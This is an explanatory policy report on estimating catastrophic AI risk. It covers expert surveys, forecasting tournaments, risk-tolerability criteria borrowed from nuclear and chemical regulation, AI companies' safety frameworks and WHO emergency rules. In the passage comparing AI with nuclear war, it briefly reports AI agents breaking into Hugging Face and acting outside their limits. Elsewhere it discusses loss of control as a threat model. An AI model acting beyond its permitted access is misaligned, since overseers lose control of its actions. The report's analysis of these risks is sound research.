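| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent. With mitigation, five stayed above that level: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what any actual law would achieve.

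The experts agreed more about who should act than about the odds. For most risks, they gave the greatest responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

### How to read the percentages

The researchers did not ask for a combined probability of catastrophe, and in the press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), they warned against calculating one from their results. The risk categories overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added or treated as independent. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the result could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding up 18 risks of 10 per cent would give an impossible 180 per cent, and treating them as independent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1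 − 0.9¹⁸). If instead the same few events accounted for every category, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 21.5 per cent.

The severity scale creates a bigger problem by grouping very unequal harms together. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, locked the world into authoritarian rule or produced a total surveillance state. But $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, while Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

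Losses could also build up slowly. One participant doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years, and called $20 billion a year the catastrophic level. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), although AI caused only part of those losses. For some of the 24 risks, a high probability of "catastrophe" may therefore mean that an existing problem will continue.

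The results also depend on which experts took part. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and from participants' suggestions of colleagues, and 163 of them took part. They also advertised through professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. Participants also rated only the subjects they knew, and specialists may overrate the dangers of their own field. Only nine participants worked for leading AI companies, and 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

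The published figures are means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine experts say 5 per cent and one says 80 per cent, the mean is 12.5 per cent. The intervals in the table show how far the mean might have moved with a different selection of similar experts, not how wrong the experts might be as a group.

### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The other 89 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. From June to October, participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. No one can yet check a forecast about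 2100, so for such questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 2 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more.

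Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, calls it puzzling that rational people with money at stake did not converge after months of argument and millions of words. A follow-up study brought concerned experts and sceptics together to find out why. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reports that the concerned group pointed to more intelligent species that had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics expected sweeping changes to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and new data about AI will not easily resolve a disagreement about what counts as a good argument.

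Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen.

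Because the superforecasters made the larger error on AI, their expectations of slow progress deserve less weight. The error is a weaker reason to reject their extinction estimate, since someone could have predicted the gold medal and still expected people to keep control of AI. The participants who did best on the short-term questions did not consistently rate long-term risk as high or as low.

The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who warn of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

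### Forecasts from 2026

The same panel answered new questions about catastrophe from the Forecasting Research Institute between 19 May and 10 June 2026, giving separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress in AI. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If progress is slow, the median expert gives AI a 0.08 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 2 per cent chance by 2100. With rapid progress these figures rise to 1 and 10 per cent.

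| Harm caused by AI | Who answered | By | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Experts, 2026 | 2050 | 62% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Superforecasters, 2026 | 2050 | 70% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | Experts, 2026, slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 12% |
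| Death of a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | About 2% |
| Human extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |

Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than experts did. They evidently take the risks of AI in general seriously, and disagree with experts mostly about whether a disaster could grow to the size of a world war or beyond. Some forecasters thought it would not, because smaller disasters would first push governments to act.

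*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post about the panel's first report, objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence, leaving no option for people who expected less progress. AI's progress since then has weakened this objection. The forecasts also don't separate the effect of faster progress from the effects of everything else that would differ in a world with faster progress, including how governments respond.

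### The case against using the numbers

In their assessment for RAND, Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and chose not to focus on probabilities. Deep uncertainty means that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its possible states are. Giving a single percentage would hide that uncertainty, for nuclear war as well as for AI. They instead described how bad each hazard could be, whether the risk was rising and how good the evidence was. Officials can use this information without deciding which forecast to trust.

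Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, regard AI as a normal technology. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a *reference class*. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, but this would describe today's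 AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

With a trusted model, people can estimate the risk of an event that no one has observed. No one has watched an asteroid devastate the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to the end of humanity. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by comparing its computing power with the brain's, but these estimates don't show whether people could control it.

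That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1 per cent and so rates a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and the small effect on their scores is hard to distinguish from luck. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

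This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If they answered the same questions and every question concerned an event with a probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their case in calling such exaggeration "empirically undetectable", but they are still right in practice, because hardly anyone has a record of 1,000 forecasts about rare disasters, and a record on ordinary disasters might not carry over to AI.

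The essay suggests that the published estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. The essay's political argument is that a democratic government owes people reasons they can examine before it restricts what they may build or publish, and that a guess is not such a reason. This argument doesn't depend on the estimates being too high.

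### Replies, and the comparison with nuclear war

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would "increase" the risk, as they claim. They answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a respectable principle, but it rests on a view about which mistake would be worse and doesn't show that the risk is low. A regulator who instead required developers to prove that their product was safe would conclude from the same uncertainty that restrictions were justified.

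Forecasters also defend probability estimates as a way of holding people to account. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities show over time who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. A politician's forecast of 70 per cent can be scored against what happens, unlike a statement that a danger is "serious". This is a good defence of forecasts for the next few years, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction happened.

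The strongest reply is that governments already act on other dangers without reliable probabilities. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so past cases can't be used to estimate the probability of one either. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Nobody has been able to check this guess, but the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless set up a direct communications link the following year. Similarly, no one is known to have caused an engineered pandemic, yet most countries have joined a treaty against biological weapons, and many governments restrict work on the most dangerous pathogens.

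The comparison with nuclear war and engineered pandemics is limited because people know how those disasters could happen, even if they disagree about how often they might. Warheads exist, and scientists can already make some viruses from pieces of DNA. AI that helps terrorists make a virus is a comparable risk, because it gives more people access to a known danger. Loss of control on a scale that threatens humanity is not yet comparable, since experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can act outside their limits, but not that they could defeat a determined effort to shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to precise probabilities of extinction, and much weaker as an objection to precautions against AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks.

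### Deciding without an agreed probability

A government usually needs to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular measure, not the exact risk. A doctoral researcher writing on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog therefore suggests starting with the decision and working out the probability at which it would change.

Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths by a tenth. At $13 million per death prevented, the value that American transport officials use, the disaster would cost $13 trillion. The programme pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above about 0.08 per cent a year ($1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $13 trillion)). Someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should both support it. Now suppose halting the most advanced AI would remove the danger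 completely but cost $500 billion a year. This is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above about 3.8 per cent, so the same two people would disagree.

The method works only if the loss is finite. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. Any probability of extinction above zero then justifies almost any measure against it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

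When a decision does depend on the probability, a range describes the estimates more accurately than an average. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that means mislead when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred, because the highest ones dominate. Half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25 and 12 per cent, and that range tells a minister more than the single figure of 3 per cent.

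A range still doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Your evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Up to four sides could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is four in six. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is one in three. The three numbers would converge as you saw more sides.

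An expert who gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction could mean that a quarter of the evidence points to it and three quarters points against it. The expert could also mean that there is hardly any evidence, and that a quarter of it points to extinction. In the second case Belief is close to zero and Plausibility is close to one. Lohn recommends that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. The answers would still be guesses, and Lohn concedes that different ways of combining them across experts can give very different results. But an official could use them to decide whether to pay for protection or for research. If the evidence is thin on both sides, research may be very valuable.

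Scenarios let officials plan without choosing one number. They can take the panel's slow and rapid futures, ask what each would require, and prepare for both. To tell which future is arriving, they also need *leading indicators*, measurements that change before a disaster happens. To find them, the Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with "conditional trees", in which experts name nearer events that would change their estimate of the final risk, and researchers rank those events by how much they would reveal. Cybercrime losses are one possible indicator. The median expert on the 2026 panel expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI's reports before then will help show which path is closer.

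Forecasters can do fairly well at questions like these. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts made a year ahead were close to the actual scores on several tests, although they underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of this kind, but they warn against indicators that measure the wrong thing. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which does not show how AI would behave in a power station.

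Finally, a government can look for policies that work under many assumptions. Analysts list a wide range of possible futures, test each policy in all of them, look for the conditions in which it fails and revise it. Screening synthetic DNA orders and improving cybersecurity at hospitals and power companies both do well in such a test, because they help whether or not AI is behind the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", but the reader who criticised their essay also asked whether the policies would be enough if the risk were high.

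DNA screening and hospital security might not be enough against an AI system that people could no longer control. Halting the most advanced AI might be enough, but it would be a very expensive mistake if the danger turned out to be small. No policy does well in both cases, so a government choosing between these policies must decide how much risk it is willing to accept.

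## What level of risk would be too high?

Many regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors decide how much risk to accept by using a *tolerability criterion*, a rule for how likely a harm of a given size may be before someone must reduce the risk or stop the activity. A government can't simply copy these criteria for AI, but they show what it would have to decide.

### Three bands of risk

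The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sorts risks into three bands. If a risk is *intolerable*, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is *broadly acceptable*, the operator only has to follow established good practice. Between these bands, a risk is *tolerable* only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

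HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit on one person's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". It classes a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

Most of the argument is about the middle band. HSE traces the meaning of "reasonably practicable" to a Court of Appeal case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, turns this into two questions for the operator: what more could I do, and why have I not done it? The operator can reject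 a measure as too costly only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a safety valve costs £1 million and would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over its lifetime. At £1.65 million per death prevented, HSE's figure for 2008, the benefit is £330,000, a third of the cost. An operator near the bottom of the middle band could probably refuse to fit the valve, but one near the top would have to fit it, because the guide mentions a suggested cost-to-benefit ratio of up to ten to one there.

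HSE acknowledges that its upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, the risk of death for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000. HSE also expects operators to follow good practice, whatever their estimated risk. AI developers have far less established practice to follow, so a regulator would have to depend more on risk estimates, which are much less reliable for AI.

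Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1 per cent to their existing risk of fatal cancer. If 1 in 2,000 people dies in an accident each year, the plant may add an annual risk of up to 1 in 2 million. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the commission uses these goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

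Limits on one person's risk work badly for a disaster that could kill everyone at once. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year, nobody's risk would exceed the British limit for the public, yet the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1 per cent. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on both sides of this limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3 per cent is roughly 1 in 2,600 a year.

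### The F-N curve

Regulators use an *F-N curve* to judge the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts plot the curve for a plant, and the risk is too high if the curve rises above a limit line at any point.

HSE sets one point on such a line by treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the installations, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after the operators had made improvements.

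To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, one can assume that an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the limit becomes F = 0.01/N. HSE's guide for inspectors made the same assumption and set the limit for broadly acceptable risks a hundred times lower.

A steeper line gives large accidents more weight. If an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare, the line through the same starting point is F = 0.5/N². The Netherlands has used a line of this steepness for chemical plants.

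| Deaths | Limit under F = 0.01/N | Limit under F = 0.5/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 820 million or more (a tenth of humanity) | 1 in 82 billion | About 1 in 1.3 quintillion |

HSE's guide says that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight, and it tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. A regulator who follows the steeper line may spend money on preventing a rare disaster when the same money would have saved more lives if spent on preventing ordinary accidents. But a very large disaster can destroy the hospitals and governments that would limit the damage from a smaller one, and extinction is permanent. The case for a steeper line is therefore stronger for AI than for a chemical plant, at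 least for the largest disasters.

Regulators disagree widely about what level of risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000 a year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. The activities differ, but a 100,000-fold gap is hard to explain by that alone.

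### Applying the British limit to AI

In the 2025 Delphi survey, experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities over five years. If the danger is the same every year, this is a frequency of about 0.048 a year. The extended British line allows a million deaths, the survey's threshold for a catastrophe, once in 100 million years. The experts' figure is about five million times higher than that, and nearly 100 billion times higher than the steeper line allows.

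These ratios are much less reliable than they look. The British criterion covers a single site, while the survey covers a whole industry. If 1,000 plants were each at the limit, their combined accident frequency would be 1,000 times the limit, and the ratio would fall from five million to about 5,000. The survey also counted losses above $100 billion and intangible harms. If only a hundredth of the experts' probability concerned a million deaths, the ratio would fall to about 50. The remaining gap could disappear if the experts had overestimated the danger fiftyfold, which is possible because their figure is based on opinion rather than accident records.

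Even lower forecasts that count only deaths are still far above the limit. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave AI a 0.08 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow. That is roughly 1 in 6,000 a year, more than ten million times the limit of 1 in 82 billion. Almost anyone who thinks such a disaster is possible will give it a probability far above that limit.

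Extending the line so far is the weakest step. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A developer also could not demonstrate that its model met a limit of 1 in 82 billion a year. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, but aircraft engineers can test parts separately and combine their failure rates. An AI developer cannot calculate the risk of loss of control that way, so it would have to argue that the model was incapable of causing the disaster, or that something would reliably stop it.

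### Would the nuclear industry accept such a risk?

Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-wrote the survey paper, said in the press release carried by GlobeNewswire that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as "intolerable". Saeri and colleagues are more careful in a note to the paper, where they describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing 24 risks, "not an objective threshold", and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. But they also write in their discussion that many risk frameworks would find a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable.

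The comparison with nuclear power looks different on the survey's own scale. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each cost well over $100 billion, so both would count as catastrophic. Two such accidents in about 70 years of civil nuclear power imply a chance of roughly 13 per cent in any five years. If financial losses count, this mature industry has therefore exceeded the 10 per cent level.

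Thompson could reply that people did find this intolerable, since Japan shut down all its reactors for a time after Fukushima and Germany closed its own for good. But the claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear power depends on how much of the probability the experts gave was for mass death or permanent dictatorship, and the survey did not measure those outcomes separately.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

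A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. For example, a regulator might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Testers can measure a model's abilities much more easily than its effect on the number of attacks. However, the risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared.

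Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose using a threshold for risk to set a threshold for ability. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. The developer then mainly tests for that level of ability.

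Suppose, for example, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon that could kill 1,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1 in a million chance of success. Access to a certain model raises this to 1 in 10,000, so the yearly chance of an attack rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the threshold above. The developer could release the model only with safeguards that stopped about 99 of every 100 groups from getting useful help. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000. The number of groups matters as much as the model's ability, and intelligence agencies know more about that number than AI companies do.

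Koessler and colleagues think this approach would correct a common mistake. Companies have tended to ask whether an ability could lead to a disaster without asking how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict. The approach would also help companies treat different dangers consistently, since they could set thresholds for hacking and biology that allow the same expected number of deaths.

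Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. They don't think current estimates are reliable enough to be the only basis for a release decision. Under their proposal, risk thresholds would inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it.

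Measuring an increase in risk also requires choosing a baseline. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, a new one may seem to add almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. The top band of Britain's risk framework uses the same language. But the companies could define their thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people would use a model. They could therefore keep the promise without stating an acceptable probability, and most of those that published thresholds around that time defined them by capabilities.

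The European Commission's voluntary code of July 2025 requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities, models may improve later and people may get around safeguards. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they find both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

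The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but lets them do so in words or numbers. They can call a risk "moderate", or give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could therefore both report a "moderate" risk when their probability estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must do so in advance, so that they can't relax it when a release is near. This constrains developers, but they can still revise their frameworks between releases. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its main safety policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so fast, but it makes a threshold set in advance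 less binding.

### What the companies' frameworks state

OpenAI uses two overlapping documents. It wrote one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework sorts cyber risks into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources already do. One in the middle tier lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but the framework's section on accepting risk gives no figure for them.

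The other document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two capability thresholds. The company explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

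In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused all work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. A capability threshold can therefore lead to action before anyone has estimated the probability of harm. The case also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

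By November OpenAI had introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and required a safety review before each stage from research to public release. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic has moved away from promising to achieve an acceptable level of risk on its own. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still lists capability thresholds. The company would cross one of them if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research made progress twice as fast. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standard for the industry is a "strong argument"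 that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also publishes reports that weigh the risks of its models against their benefits. In the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, it states its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, and to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026 but did not weaken any existing safeguards. Anthropic argues that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

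Anthropic's argument could be correct, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it. HSE does not let a chemical company exceed the limit on the grounds that a competitor's plant would be worse, and it doesn't need to, because the same rules apply to both plants. Without common rules, an AI company that keeps to a strict limit may lose business to one that doesn't.

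### Who should set the level?

AI companies largely decide for themselves what level of risk is too high. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Even if these leaders are conscientious, their company receives the income from a release while other people bear most of the risk.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities. Neither proposal specifies how much risk to allow.

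British nuclear regulation offers a model for making the decision in public. In 1988, prompted by Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, HSE published an account that compared nuclear risks with others and explained how operators controlled them. HSE rejected the view that public discussion would only provoke needless objections. At Canvey Island, too, experts estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it and ministers judged whether it was tolerable. A government could follow the same order for AI, but it would need to combine information from the companies about their models with its own intelligence about possible attackers.

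The ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island were answerable to the people who lived there, but an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision. If each country sets its own limit, the weakest limit among countries with a leading AI developer in effect sets the risk for everyone.

### Can benefits justify a risk of extinction?

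People tolerate industrial risks for the sake of jobs, cheaper goods, and services such as electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. HSE weighs costs against benefits in the middle band, but in the top band it gives priority to fairness, so a large benefit to society does not normally justify exposing someone to an intolerable risk.

Koessler and colleagues give benefits a larger role, writing that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold. They acknowledge that it is hard to weigh a scientific advance against discrimination or disinformation. Maritime regulators have used aviation's safety record to calculate how much benefit should outweigh one death, measuring benefits by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and would count money spent on a harmful product as a benefit.

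One argument against accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for benefits is that nobody would be left to compensate if it happened. Those killed would include many people who had never agreed to the gamble or expected to gain from it, and future generations would never exist. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy parent of young children would refuse, but they cannot choose separately when the risk is extinction.

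Refusing every risk of extinction is not possible either. AI might help prevent other disasters that could end humanity, such as an engineered plague. If AI reduced those risks by more than the risk it added, even someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would have a reason to build it.

The choice is often also between building a system now and building it later, when developers may know how to control it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, so a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points would save about the same number of lives on average. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that, even without counting future generations. People who do count them would accept a much longer delay, but those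 who expect a less careful developer to overtake in the meantime might not accept any.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it would be better to forgo superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future, and urged other leading laboratories to adopt the same principle, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). Taken literally, this principle would forbid any system with even a tiny chance of escaping control. But OpenAI also proposed letting developers pass each new capability threshold after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and raising the limits on how far AI may surpass people as confidence in safety grew. Since no safeguard is certain to work, someone would still have to decide how small the remaining chance of losing control must be.

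## What do official classifications of other large risks set in motion?

An official classification matters when it obliges somebody to act. Classifications of disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and large banks all do this, but the obligations vary a good deal in strength. The best-known classification, for outbreaks, leads mainly to advice, while a little-known list of large banks costs the banks on it billions of dollars.

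### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) acts under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the amended rules. The procedure starts in the country where an outbreak occurs. Officials there must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, they answer four questions:

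- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. This threshold is low, because an event can count as serious when hardly anyone is ill yet, and enquiries from the foreign press are enough to answer yes to the question about travel and trade.

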